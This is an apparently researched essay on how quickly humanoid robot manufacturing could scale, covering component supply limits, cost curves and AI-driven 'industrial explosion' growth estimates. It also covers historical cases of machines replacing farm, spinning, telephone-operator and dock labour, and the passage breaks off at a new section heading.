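A new factory takes time to build, however much customers pay. Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière consider six to nine months realistic for a robot factory in China when cost is not a constraint. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more, but refitting a car plant can take six to ten months.

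One estimate of the floor space needed to build humanoids is based on RoboFab, Agility's 70,000-square-foot factory, which has a target of 10,000 robots a year. At 60% of that target, it would make about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, close to the 0.1 cars per square foot of a car plant. By this estimate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. But RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so reaching even 60% of its target would require at least a twelvefold increase.

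Suppliers already make enough cameras, batteries and ordinary bearings for many times today's robot output. Reducers, the gears that give a joint its torque, would run out first. For each type of reducer:

most humanoids per year = world output ÷ number per humanoid

| Type of reducer | World output per year | Number per humanoid | Most humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
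| Cycloidal | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

The supply of torque sensors and precise encoders would limit production to 1.25 million humanoids a year, and the supply of servo motors would limit it to about 4.5 million. These limits assume humanoid makers could buy the world's entire supply of each part. In practice, they would compete with makers of robot arms, who would need about 3.4 million reducers a year to build 570,000 six-joint arms.

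The limit also depends on how complex the robots' hands are. Denain and Rivière's parts list is for a robot with simple hands, but they count roughly 50 actuators in each hand of the current Optimus. If most makers used similar hands, a humanoid could need three times as many reducers. If all the additional reducers were strain wave reducers, current output would be enough for only about 210,000 robots a year. Existing suppliers also may not be equipped to make strain wave reducers small enough for fingers.

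Reducer suppliers can expand because their manufacturing requires precision but no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 even without a surge, enough for 1.5–3 million humanoids a year. With a surge, they think it could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5–15 million.

A count of parts misses political limits on supply. For example, McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* rates motor supply as low-risk, but many motors need rare-earth magnets. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) lists restricted supplies of those magnets from China among Optimus's unsolved problems.

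Denain and Rivière conclude that, after a surge at the end of 2027, humanoid makers could clearly reach a rate of 1.5–3 million a year by the end of 2030. They find 5–10 million plausible if suppliers expand aggressively. They think more than 15 million would take unusual luck and simple robot hands. These estimates are lower than the range from past emergencies because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. For comparison, TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) includes a market forecast of 500,000 humanoids in 2030.

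Even if factories built 10 million robots a year, replacing most manual workers would take a long time. If each robot lasted three years, the number in use would level off at 30 million. Working two shifts a day at a third of a person's speed, they would do the work of 20 million people, but billions of people do physical jobs.

### How costs fall as output grows

Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. The experience curve describes this as a fixed percentage cut in unit cost each time cumulative output, the total number ever made, doubles:

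new cost = old cost × (1 − cut)^(number of doublings)

Todd assumes that cost falls 20% each time production doubles, as with solar power. Ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, would reduce the cost of a $100,000 humanoid to about $10,700, since 0.8¹⁰ is 0.107. An eleventh would reduce it to $8,600. Todd thinks the cost could eventually fall to between $1,000 and $2,000, because a humanoid contains only about a tenth as much material as a car.

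The robot's final price depends heavily on how much each doubling cuts it. Todd cites estimates of 5–40% for other industries. After ten doublings, a 5% cut each time would leave the price at $60,000, while a 40% cut would bring it to $600.

Todd also applies the curve to yearly production instead of cumulative output, which makes ten doublings seem closer than they are. Manufacturers had built roughly 60,000 modern humanoids by September 2026, so ten doublings would bring the total to about 60 million. If output rose steadily to 10 million a year by the end of 2030, the total would reach only about 8 million, which is seven doublings and would bring the cost to about $21,000. AGIBOT alone had made 20,000 humanoids by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). If its cost per robot fell 20% with each doubling, it would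 have to build about 170,000 in total to halve that cost.

In the 40-second example, a $10,000 robot with the same servicing, supervision and idle time would make each part for 4.9 cents, compared with 12.5 cents for the worker. But if the robot needed a $60,000 station that lasted three years, each part would cost 15.4 cents and the worker would be cheaper.

### Could car factories make a billion robots a year?

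Todd argues that car makers could switch to robots as they switched to tanks and planes in the Second World War. The estimate is based on weight:

90 million cars × 1,500 kg × 50% ÷ 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots a year

The 50% allows for losses in conversion. Todd rounds the result to a billion and thinks manufacturers might reach that number in less than five years.

Weight is a poor measure of what a factory can make. A billion humanoids with six planetary reducers each would need 6 billion reducers, 2,000 times current output. Estimating from floor space also gives a lower number. If a humanoid takes up about as much factory space as a car, as Denain and Rivière's figures imply, converting every car plant in the world would yield about 80 million robots a year.

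Tesla is now testing the idea at its factory in Fremont, California. The old line could make 100,000 cars a year, according to Digital Today (2026), and Tesla designed its replacement to make a million robots a year. That is ten robots per car, slightly more than Todd assumed. But Tesla kept only the building; it dismantled the car line in 46 days and is installing new equipment made for Optimus.

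*Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that most of that equipment was in place by October and that Musk expected reaching full speed to take "a year, maybe longer." In December, Musk said that Tesla had designed almost every part of Optimus from scratch, so it has to make the parts itself or help suppliers learn how (Infobae, *Elon Musk quiere que Tesla fabrique un Cybercab cada 10 segundos*, 2026). He had earlier promised low-volume production in 2025 and hoped for high-volume production in 2026 (Fortune, 2026), but those dates have slipped.

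So far, clearing the building has gone faster than the rest of the work. If Optimus used as many planetary reducers as the robot in Epoch's parts list, this factory alone, at full production, would need twice as many reducers as the world currently makes.

To get from 64,000 humanoids a year to a billion in five years, output would have to grow almost sevenfold every year, faster than in any of the wartime cases. Todd also gives a slower path that doesn't use car factories, in which output doubles every year, going from 10,000 to a billion in 17 years. Starting from the 2026 rate, it would take 14 years. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster.

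### Robots that build robots

All of these estimates are too low if robots can staff the factories, mines and power plants needed to build more robots. Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, 2025) uses two methods to reach a rough estimate that the number of robots could then double about once a year.

One starts from the equipment and buildings that manufacturers use:

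doubling time = value of physical capital ÷ value it produces per year

American manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value in 2022 for every dollar of physical capital. If they put all of that value into new capital, they would double their stock in about two years. This estimate leaves out the cost of labour, but Davidson and Hadshar expect round-the-clock operation to make up for that. They also expect AI to run factories well enough to cut the doubling time to a year or less.

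The other asks how soon a robot could earn the cost of building another:

doubling time = cost of a robot ÷ value of its work per year

An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would earn enough to buy another in five months. Davidson and Hadshar raise this estimate to one to two years, because companies would have to build new factories and would pay extra to build them quickly. They then lower it to about a year, assuming that AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

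Both estimates assume that AI controls robots as well as people control their own bodies. The second estimate would be very different with today's robots. A robot that works around the clock at a third of an average worker's speed does $40,000 worth of work a year, so it takes two and a half years to cover the cost of another robot. If each robot wears out after three years, the number of robots barely grows.

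*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar doubling time using US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another and what equipment they own. Binder calculates the fastest rate at which a fully automated economy could grow by reinvesting everything it makes, using 2017 production methods. The table shows the results for factories that run day and night, taken from *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* in Binder's longer, more detailed series. Each row adds a cost to those included in the rows above it.

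| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| $30,000 robots and their computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Delays of one month for equipment and six for buildings | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The price of robots matters little here because robots make up only 1.4% of such an economy's output. Most of the output is buildings, machinery, metals and vehicles.

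### Materials, energy and delays

Shortages of metal and power, a common objection to the idea that robots could keep making more robots, would slow growth in Binder's model but not stop it. Poorer ores might require two or three times as much mining equipment for copper and nickel, but higher costs across all the metals slow growth by only about 0.02 a year. Oil is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains. Switching to solar power with batteries would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 to about 1.5 years, and switching to nuclear power would lengthen it to about 1.4.

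The effect of delays is harder to judge. A two-year wait for every new building would stretch the doubling time to 1.4 years, and delays in transporting and installing equipment would add a little more. But a new mine can take over a decade from first exploration to production. Mining companies could open many mines at once, so each doubling wouldn't have to take ten years, but they would have to find the deposits and commit the money long before anyone needed the ore.

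The first doubling would be the slowest, because today's economy makes too little machinery. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* estimates that doubling energy output would take about four years with realistic delays, and the next doubling roughly half as long. Dismantling existing buildings and equipment for reuse would save a few months at most. The number of robots would pass 20 million around the fourth year, broadly in line with Epoch's range for a surge in demand. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* puts the fastest possible doubling time at four to eight months once companies redesign production around machines.

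In the model, robots can do every job in the chain, including repairs, construction and mining. Binder argues that a few exceptions wouldn't matter much. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. But his argument holds only if robots have already taken over the other 19 tasks, including building robots. Tesla's workers still build robots partly by hand.

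## How tractors and harvesting machines replaced farm labour

Even if factories could build millions of capable robots a year, employers would buy them only if they thought each was worth the price. American farmers faced the same choice with tractors, cotton pickers and tomato harvesters between about 1910 and 1970. These machines eventually replaced most of the farmers' horses and a large share of their workers, but working versions often existed for years before many farmers wanted one.

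### When a farm should buy a machine

Two American inventors patented mechanical reapers for cutting grain in 1833 and 1834, but farmers bought few of them until the mid-1850s. The traditional explanation for the surge was the Crimean War, which limited Russian grain exports and raised wheat prices. According to the Richmond Fed, the economist Paul David proposed in the 1960s that earlier sales had been low because most American farms were too small for a reaper to be profitable.

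Economists call David's approach the threshold model. A machine costs its owner about the same each year whether it works on ten acres or a hundred, but the labour it saves grows with the acreage. A farm should therefore buy when:

yearly fixed cost < value of labour saved per acre × acres

The smallest farm that should buy is then:

threshold acres = yearly fixed cost ÷ value of labour saved per acre

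This is the same reasoning used earlier to find how many parts a factory must make before a special-purpose machine pays off, but with acres instead of parts.

Suppose a machine costs $50 a year and saves one day's work per acre, and a day's work costs $1. The threshold for breaking even is then 50 acres. Suppose also that a county has 60 farms of 20 acres, 30 of 40 acres and 10 of 80 acres.

| Change | Threshold | Farms that should use the machine |
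|---|---|---|
| None | 50 acres | 10 of 100 |
| Wage rises to $1.50 a day | 33 acres | 40 of 100 |
| Machine's yearly cost falls to $30 | 30 acres | 40 of 100 |
| Three neighbours share each machine | 50 acres between them | 100 of 100 |

A 50% rise in wages quadruples the number of buyers, because many farms were just below the old size threshold. David argued that before the 1850s surge, the average grain farm had grown as production shifted to the Midwest, where farms were larger, and the threshold had fallen as labour there became more expensive relative to reapers.

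The model treats each farm's size as fixed, but farmers often changed it to suit the machine. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) describes a 1916 Illinois survey in which about a third of the owners who found their tractors profitable had expanded their farms, by an average of 120 acres. Farmers could also hire a tractor with its driver. Between 1905 and 1909, hired machines did about 44% of the petrol-tractor ploughing in the western United States and Canada. A tractor could also raise a farm's income even if it cost more per acre than horses, because it could plough more land before the season ended.

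### The tractor

The table shows how tractors spread, using Olmstead and Rhode's figures. Draft power is the pulling power of all the tractors, horses and mules on farms.

| Year | US farms with a tractor | Iowa, Kansas and nearby states | Mississippi, Alabama and nearby states | Tractors' share of draft power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.6% | 8.4% | 0.5% | 11% |
| 1930 | 13.5% | 26.5% | 2.1% | 40% |
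| 1940 | 23.1% | 44.7% | 3.6% | 65% |
| 1950 | 46.9% | 71.8% | 18.8% | 88% |
| 1959 | 72.3% | 88.0% | 47.2% | 97% (1960) |

The tractors of the 1900s were huge and could plough but couldn't weed between rows of crops. They also broke down often. One early buyer, an agricultural engineer, recalled that before air filters improved, his tractors lost power and needed valve work within a year.

A farmer who bought a tractor still needed horses for other jobs and had to feed them all year. As late as 1940, about four fifths of farms with a tractor also kept horses or mules. The tractor therefore saved much less money than a comparison of ploughing costs alone would suggest.

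Manufacturers removed these limits one at a time. In 1924 International Harvester introduced the Farmall, the first general-purpose tractor that could work among growing row crops. Its engine could also power the equipment it towed. In 1932 another manufacturer introduced rubber tyres, which let tractors do the hauling that horses had done. Within six years, 95% of new American tractors had them. General-purpose models made up 85% of tractor sales by 1940, and by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses for any task.

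Horses also became cheaper as tractors spread. Adjusted for inflation, a mature horse cost less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915. Feed prices fell too, partly because tractors increased the supply of crops. Lower prices kept horses competitive for farmers who already had them, especially in the South.

Horse breeders responded to the tractor much faster than farms did. A foal takes about three years to become a working horse, so breeders had to guess demand three years ahead. By the mid-1920s, when only about 7% of farms had a tractor, horses made up 15–30% of investment in new farm power in most years. The average age of working animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935. Counting the machines in use can make adoption look slow long after buyers have switched to the new technology.

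### Why tractors took so long

Using a threshold model, Sally Clarke estimated that twice as many Corn Belt farmers should have owned tractors in 1929 as did. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, by Manuelli and Seshadri, questioned whether farmers had been slow to adopt them. Price alone can't explain why farmers bought so many more tractors in the 1940s than in the 1920s, because a mid-sized one cost about the same after inflation. But tractors had improved by the 1940s, and labour had become more expensive.

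The model assumes that farmers choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, workers and land each year, and can rent any of them in any amount, so there is no minimum farm size for using a tractor. Its inputs include actual wages, prices and an index of tractor quality, which more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Farm wages halved between 1930 and 1934, then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses needed more labour than tractors did, so the rise in wages increased the cost of using horses more.

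With these inputs, the model closely followed the actual number of tractors. When Manuelli and Seshadri held wages at their 1910 level, it predicted about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. When they held tractor quality at its 1910 level, it predicted far too few in every decade. Holding horse prices constant made almost no difference, because the price of the animal was a small part of the cost of working with horses. This result conflicts with Olmstead and Rhode's view that cheap horses helped delay the tractor.

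Manuelli and Seshadri fitted their model partly to the same tractor numbers that it explains, so the close match isn't an independent test. Olmstead and Rhode, who compared states over time, also found that better machines mattered a lot. Growth in farm size explained about 8% of the rise in tractor ownership (measured as the logarithm of the odds that a farm had one), and cheaper tractors and fuel relative to wages explained another 22%. Most of the rest came from changes that affected all states in the same years, including better designs and the spread of information.

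Farmers at first lacked a tractor that could do nearly all of a horse's jobs. They had one by the late 1930s, but wages were still low after the Depression. Tractor ownership doubled in the 1940s, once labour had also become expensive.

Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1944 tractors were saving 1.7 billion hours of work a year compared with 1917–1921, or about 8% of all farm labour. Almost half of the saving was time people had spent looking after animals. By 1960 the saving had reached at least 3.4 billion hours a year, the work of 1.7 million full-time workers. This accounts for about 27% of the fall in farm employment since 1910. The rest had other causes, including the harvesting machines that tractors pulled or powered.

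### The cotton picker

Tractors came late to the South partly because workers still picked cotton by hand. A landowner who ploughed with a tractor and let workers go in spring might have too few people to pick the crop in autumn.

Inventors had tried to mechanise cotton picking for a century. In the 1930s, the brothers John and Mack Rust had a machine that did well in field trials, but it lacked a few key technical features and the Depression left little demand for it. According to *Better Opportunities or Worse?* (Grove and Heinicke, 2003), the breakthrough came when engineers mounted a one-row picker on the back of a Farmall tractor and drove it down the rows in reverse. The picker's wet, barbed spindles rotated through the plant and pulled out the cotton. International Harvester began commercial production in 1948.

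The table combines Grove and Heinicke's costs, in cents per pound of cotton at 1960 prices, with dates from *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (Heinicke and Grove, 2008).

| Region | Machine and hand cost, 1949 | Machine and hand cost, 1964 | Average state reached 10% machine-picked | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 6.9 and 13.1 | 3.3 and 10.5 | 1951 | 11 |
| Mississippi Delta states | 9.4 and 11.8 | 5.6 and 7.7 | 1953 | 14 |
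| Southeast | 11.1 and 10.7 | 8.0 and 8.5 | 1960 | 9 |

Across the Cotton Belt, the share of cotton picked by machine rose from 10% to 90% in about 16 years. That was quick but not extraordinary, since Heinicke and Grove cite a study of 265 innovations in which the most common range was 15 to 30 years.

The order in which regions switched to machine picking mostly fits the costs. Western fields were large and flat, yields were nearly double the Southeast's, and a machine there could work four times as many hours in a season. In the Southeast, machine picking did not become consistently cheaper than hand picking until 1961, about when growers began to switch.

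Falling pay delayed the switch to machine picking, as falling horse prices may have delayed the switch to tractors. If hand picking in the Southeast had stayed at its 1949 cost, machine picking would have been consistently cheaper from 1957 instead of 1961. Falling wages could also delay the adoption of robots in the jobs they compete for.

Costs explain less in the Delta, where the machine was cheaper from the start. One plantation in Mississippi picked its whole crop with experimental machines in 1944, but a 50,000-acre plantation in Arkansas didn't start machine picking until the late 1950s. Some landowners felt obliged to keep their workers and brought in machines only as people left. Weeds were a bigger obstacle. Growers in the humid South needed people to thin and weed the fields by hand until at least the late 1950s. Until herbicides removed that need, a grower who bought a picker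 still had to find workers for early summer.

Growers and researchers also had to change the crop and how it was processed after harvest. Machine-picked cotton contained more moisture and debris, so cotton gins, which separate the fibre from the seed, needed new equipment. In 1946 Congress funded a project to adapt every stage of cotton production to the machine. Between the late 1940s and the early 1960s, average yields rose 74%, from 273 to 475 pounds an acre. If the cost of driving a picker across an acre stayed the same, the higher yield alone would have cut that cost by about 43% per pound of cotton.

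Cotton picking was mechanised faster than either the manufacturer or government experts expected. In 1947 International Harvester estimated the total potential market at 7,113 machines, but by 1963 it had sold more than 24,000 in the United States. Government experts predicted that machines could pick 10% of Arkansas's cotton by 1955, but machines picked 25%. The experts also badly underestimated how much yields would rise.

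### Did machines push cotton workers out?

Millions of workers, many of them African American, left the cotton fields after the Second World War. Some economists believe that factory wages drew them away and growers bought machines to replace them. Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev attributed 79% of the decline in hand picking to higher factory wages and 21% to machines. Donald Holley later attributed 60% to wages and 40% to machines.

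Grove and Heinicke point out that pickers' inflation-adjusted pay fell by 31% between 1949 and 1964. If growers had mainly been short of workers, pay should have risen. The fall suggests that demand for pickers was shrinking faster than supply.

To separate the causes, Grove and Heinicke estimated supply and demand for hand picking in 12 states. In their preferred estimate, cheaper machine picking accounts for 47% of the yearly decline in hand-picked cotton, and higher wages outside farming account for 4%. When they left cotton yields out of the demand equation, as earlier researchers had, the figures changed to 10% and 26%. The split is therefore uncertain, and the fall in pay is stronger evidence than these estimates that machines and policy pushed workers out.

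Federal policy also mattered. The Soil Bank programme paid cotton growers to put land under grass, which reduced planting in 1956–1958 and 1964. Hand picking fell much faster than usual in those years. Workers who lost their jobs because landowners had stopped planting were displaced by this policy rather than by machines.

The two explanations also fit different periods. Mechanical cotton pickers went on sale only in 1948, so they can't have displaced the workers who left for wartime factories. In the West, growers expanded their cotton fields until 1953 and used machines to pick the extra crop, so hand pickers kept their work at first. Heinicke and Grove find that most of the displacement in the South came after 1959, when machine picking kept growing and the hand-picked crop shrank.

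### The tomato harvester

Tomato pickers used to go through the same field several times as the fruit ripened, filling wooden boxes that held about 50 pounds each, according to Miyao and Hartsough (2010). A harvesting machine cuts down the whole plant, so it gets only one pass. With the old varieties, it would have collected green tomatoes along with the ripe ones and crushed many of them.

According to Invention & Technology, Jack Hanna, a plant scientist at the University of California, Davis, saw in 1942 that growers would need a different tomato for machine harvesting. He began breeding compact plants whose fruit ripened at about the same time and was tough enough to survive the machine. In 1949 he joined the engineer Coby Lorenzen, who was designing a one-pass harvester. In the late 1950s a colleague added a device that separated the fruit from the vines. UC Davis' *Tomato Harvester*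 reports that the fruit of the variety they chose, VF-145, also came off the stem easily.

The breeder had made the new tomatoes more alike and harder to damage, so the harvester didn't have to judge which fruit was ripe or handle each one gently. A fixture similarly simplifies the task for a scripted robot.

The harvester was on sale by 1961, but 25 machines picked only about 0.5% of California's crop that year, according to The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts*. Growers had little reason to adopt it quickly because they could hire cheap seasonal workers from Mexico, whom the United States admitted under the Bracero programme. In David's model, this cheap labour kept the threshold for adoption high.

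Growers began to worry in 1963, when rumours spread that the programme would end and they might lose 80% of their pickers. The programme ended in 1964. In 1965, about 250 machines picked 20% of the crop, according to Soundings' *Revolution in the Tomato Industry*. Vegetable Growers News' *Decades of development lead to mechanization of agriculture* (2016) gives 232 machines and 25%. By either count, the average machine picked a share of the crop at least four times as large as in 1961. By 1970 growers had 1,300 harvesters, and machines picked 95% of California's processing tomatoes, the kind used for sauce and canning.

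Tomato growers had a machine and a suitable plant before the fast phase, and lacked only a strong reason to switch, which the end of the programme gave them. They could switch so quickly only because Hanna and Lorenzen had started work long before. If growers had begun looking for a machine in 1964, they would have had no crop that it could pick.

The government had ended the bracero programme to improve pay and jobs for American farm workers. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017) tested whether ending it had worked by comparing states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had used few or none. If farmers had kept growing the same crops in the same way, removing almost half a million workers should have raised wages most in the states that lost the most. The researchers found no detectable effect on wages or employment,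 and could rule out a wage rise of the predicted size.

Clemens and colleagues explain this partly by farmers' adoption of methods that needed less labour. The expected shortage of workers seems to have been enough to make farmers buy machines, which reduced the demand for labour before wages could rise much. In the simplest version of the threshold model, by contrast, farmers buy machines after wages rise. Farmers also changed what they grew, which was presumably easier for those whose crops no machine could yet harvest.

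## How machines replaced spinners, telephone operators and dockworkers

Farmers bought tractors and harvesters one farm at a time. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, could replace most of a small city's operators in a few minutes, yet it took almost 60 years to convert the whole country. Machines also took over most of the work of dockworkers and British hand spinners. How the workers fared depended largely on whether they could get other jobs and whether anyone paid them to accept the change.

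### Hand spinning

Before about 1770, women and children across Britain spun wool, flax and cotton at home, using a wheel to twist the fibres and their fingers to draw them out. A merchant usually supplied the fibre and paid by the pound. The spinning jenny let one person spin several threads at once, and water- and steam-powered machines then moved the work into factories. Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* estimates that output per worker rose more than 100-fold between 1760 and 1830. Demand for yarn would have had to grow as much to keep as many people spinning.

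No census counted the hand spinners, so historians estimate their number from the fibre they used:

number of spinners = fibre spun per week ÷ fibre one person spins per week

The historian Craig Muldrew estimated that there were more than a million spinners by 1750. Humphries and Schneider (2018), in *Stranded spinsters*, calculated that the work would have required more than 500,000 people spinning full-time that year. Schneider's latest estimate is about 700,000 around 1770, or 8% of the British population.

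Estimates of the number of spinners depend heavily on how fast people spun. Writers at the time often said that a good spinner made a pound of yarn a day, or six pounds a week. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, found about 2.5 pounds a week in surviving records for wool, which implies 2.4 times as many spinners for the same amount of fibre. Using these lower speeds, Schneider had earlier estimated that there were between 1.18 and 1.38 million spinners in the 1770s.

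Cotton spinners lost their work first, because cotton was the easiest fibre to spin by machine. *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023) dates the effects on households from the 1780s to at least the mid-1830s. Much of the evidence for the later years comes from an 1834 government survey of poor relief. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 14% had no work for women and 34% had little or only irregular work for them.

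Schneider also compared places that appear both in this survey and in a traveller's reports from around 1770. In the earlier reports, women could find work in all of these places, although it was scarce or irregular in one, and more than 40% of the places had spinning. By 1834 none reported any spinning, and half had little or irregular work for women. Farms were also hiring fewer people in these decades, so machines can't account for all of the lost work. But several parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it.

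Factories in the 1790s paid about twice what hand spinners had typically earned. But they needed far fewer people, and many of the factories were beside rivers in the Peak District and Lancashire, too far away for a mother spinning at home in Suffolk. Even in 1851, the new factory jobs went to less than 1% of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider calculates that about 7.5% of the population would have had to find other kinds of work. Male handloom weavers gained work for a time because yarn was plentiful, but many rural families came to depend on poor relief. Parliament investigated the distress in Lancashire in 1780, but the government did nothing.

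### Did high wages bring in the spinning machines?

In the previous section's threshold model, a machine pays for itself sooner where labour is expensive. The economic historian Robert Allen uses similar reasoning to explain why Britain mechanised spinning first. In *Spinning their Wheels* (2018), he defends the claim that a full-time spinner could make a pound of yarn a day and earn 8 pence, enough to make a spinning jenny profitable in England but not in France.

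Humphries and Schneider found that the vast majority of spinners earned only 3 to 4 pence a day. Allen accepts that typical earnings were about 3.2 pence, but attributes this to short hours, assuming that most women spun for only 40% of full time. Humphries and Schneider think many spun for full days whenever they could get fibre, but produced less than half a pound.

Whether the spinner's hours matter depends on who buys the machine. A merchant who pays 3.2 pence for 0.4 pounds of yarn pays 8 pence a pound, however long it took to spin. Humphries and Schneider, in *Losing the Thread*, therefore consider the price per pound the better measure of the incentive to mechanise. After adding more than 1,500 observations, they found no trend in wages or piece rates that could explain the jenny's invention. In Allen's model, however, the spinner buys the jenny herself, so her gain depends on how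 much time it saves her and what that time is worth.

Allen also objects that many of the low figures come from workhouses and spinning schools, where the spinners were either still learning or unable to support themselves. Most of the records concern wool, although cotton was mechanised first. For cotton, he cites an 1899 American government study that implies 1.15 days of hand spinning per pound, close to his own assumption.

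The piece rates are a serious problem for the idea that rising wages explain why the jenny appeared in the 1760s. They are weaker evidence against Allen's comparison between countries, because a fair test would also need records of what French merchants paid.

### Telephone operators

In a manual telephone exchange, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. With automatic switching, the caller turned a dial, and each turn sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange until they reached the right line. Operators still handled long-distance calls, emergencies and enquiries.

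*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) treats the switch to dialling as a natural experiment, because AT&T's regional companies converted similar cities at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, in March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross found conversion dates in company archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They then compared census results before and after conversion in about 2,850 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had converted by 1940. After two or three years of preparation, smaller cities usually converted all at once, within minutes.

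After a city converted, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50–80%. That removed almost 2% of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group AT&T mainly hired from. Because turnover was as high as 40% a year, many more women lost a possible first job. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that about 14% of the women in this group born around 1900 worked as operators at some point.

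Most of this loss didn't show up in national totals. Telephone companies employed about 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, although by then almost a third of AT&T's telephones had dials. The network was growing quickly enough to need more operators in the places that hadn't converted. The total fell only in the 1930s, to 153,000.

To find out what happened to the women who already had these jobs, Feigenbaum and Gross had to follow them through marriages and name changes. They traced about 27,000 operators to the next census using family trees that people had built on a genealogy website. Where possible, they compared each operator with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood.

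Conversion made operators 8 percentage points less likely to have the same job ten years later, a drop of about a third. Women over 25 lost most, becoming about 7 points less likely to have any job. Displaced operators of all ages who still worked were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. These figures come from a census taken every ten years, so they miss shorter spells without work. In a government survey of 78 displaced operators, 51 had jobs a year later, but many had been unemployed in between and earned less than before.

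Young women who entered the labour market after the change were about as likely to work as before. More of them became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found new uses for workers whom AT&T no longer hired. Wage data are limited, but Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence that wages fell significantly. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Depression.

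This was a much better outcome than the hand spinners had, but the loss was far smaller. Dialling removed about one in 50 of young women's jobs in each city, while spinning had employed 8% of the whole British population. The operators also lived in towns with offices and shops, whereas many spinners lived in villages with little other work.

### Why AT&T took almost 60 years

Inventors had a working automatic telephone exchange by the early 1890s. AT&T began experimenting with the equipment in 1902, but it did not yet compare well with operators on cost or performance. The company installed its first dial exchange in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919, according to Conversable Economist's *Telephone Operators* (2024). Of its telephones, 32% had dial service by 1930, 60% by 1940 and all by 1978.

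In a separate paper, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) ask why AT&T took so long to automate a single task. AT&T had built its system around telephone operators, and the paper describes how the company had to adapt both the system and the machines before they could work together. Before converting an exchange, a local company needed regulators' approval, new telephones in every home, new numbers and a new directory.

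Automatic switching was also profitable only in larger markets, because manual switching became harder to manage as a network grew:

possible connections = subscribers × (subscribers − 1) ÷ 2

Machines that connected telephone calls saved less in small towns, where one operator could reach everyone from a single board, than in large cities, where a call might pass through several operators. A town with 1,000 subscribers has about 500,000 possible connections, and a city with 10,000 has about 50 million. By 1940, 86 of the 100 largest American cities had at least one dial exchange, but only 40% of the largest 500 did. The Depression slowed installations in the late 1930s, and wartime limits on copper then almost stopped them.

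### Dockworkers and the shipping container

Before containers, gangs of dockworkers carried and stacked sacks, barrels and crates one by one in a ship's hold. Now workers elsewhere pack the goods into a steel container, and a crane lifts the whole container aboard. The American trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean sent 58 containers from Newark to Houston on a converted tanker in April 1956. Marc Levinson's history *The Box* (2006) puts the cost of loading loose cargo that year at $5.83 a ton, compared with McLean's estimate of less than 16 cents a ton for his ship.

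Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller (2016), in *Estimating the Effects of the Container Revolution on World Trade*, report that dockworkers handled 1.7 tons per hour of labour in 1965 and 30 tons with containers about five years later. The labour saving over the whole journey was smaller, because some of the work moved to the warehouses where people packed and unpacked the containers.

Ports had to change before ship owners could get this saving. Manhattan's narrow piers had no room for large cranes or thousands of waiting boxes, so the work moved across the harbour to new terminals in New Jersey. Levinson reports that hirings of dockworkers in Manhattan fell by about 91% in the 12 years to 1976, although part of that work had only moved. Shipping lines also called at fewer ports. Bernhofen and colleagues report that the number of European loading ports on the route to Australia fell from 11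 to three.

Dockworkers' unions could shut down a port, so employers had to buy their agreement. On the American west coast, the 1960 Mechanization and Modernization Agreement let employers bring in machines and end rules that required extra handling. In return, employers paid $29 million over five and a half years for early retirement and guaranteed earnings, and promised not to lay off fully registered workers. In New York, a 1964 contract allowed smaller work gangs and led to a guarantee of 1,600 hours' pay a year, whether or not there was work.

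These agreements protected people who already had the jobs, though casual workers without full registration had much less protection. Employers reduced the workforce mainly by letting older workers retire and hiring fewer new ones. Hand spinners, scattered across thousands of homes, had no comparable way to demand a share of the savings.

### Why industrial robots spread slowly

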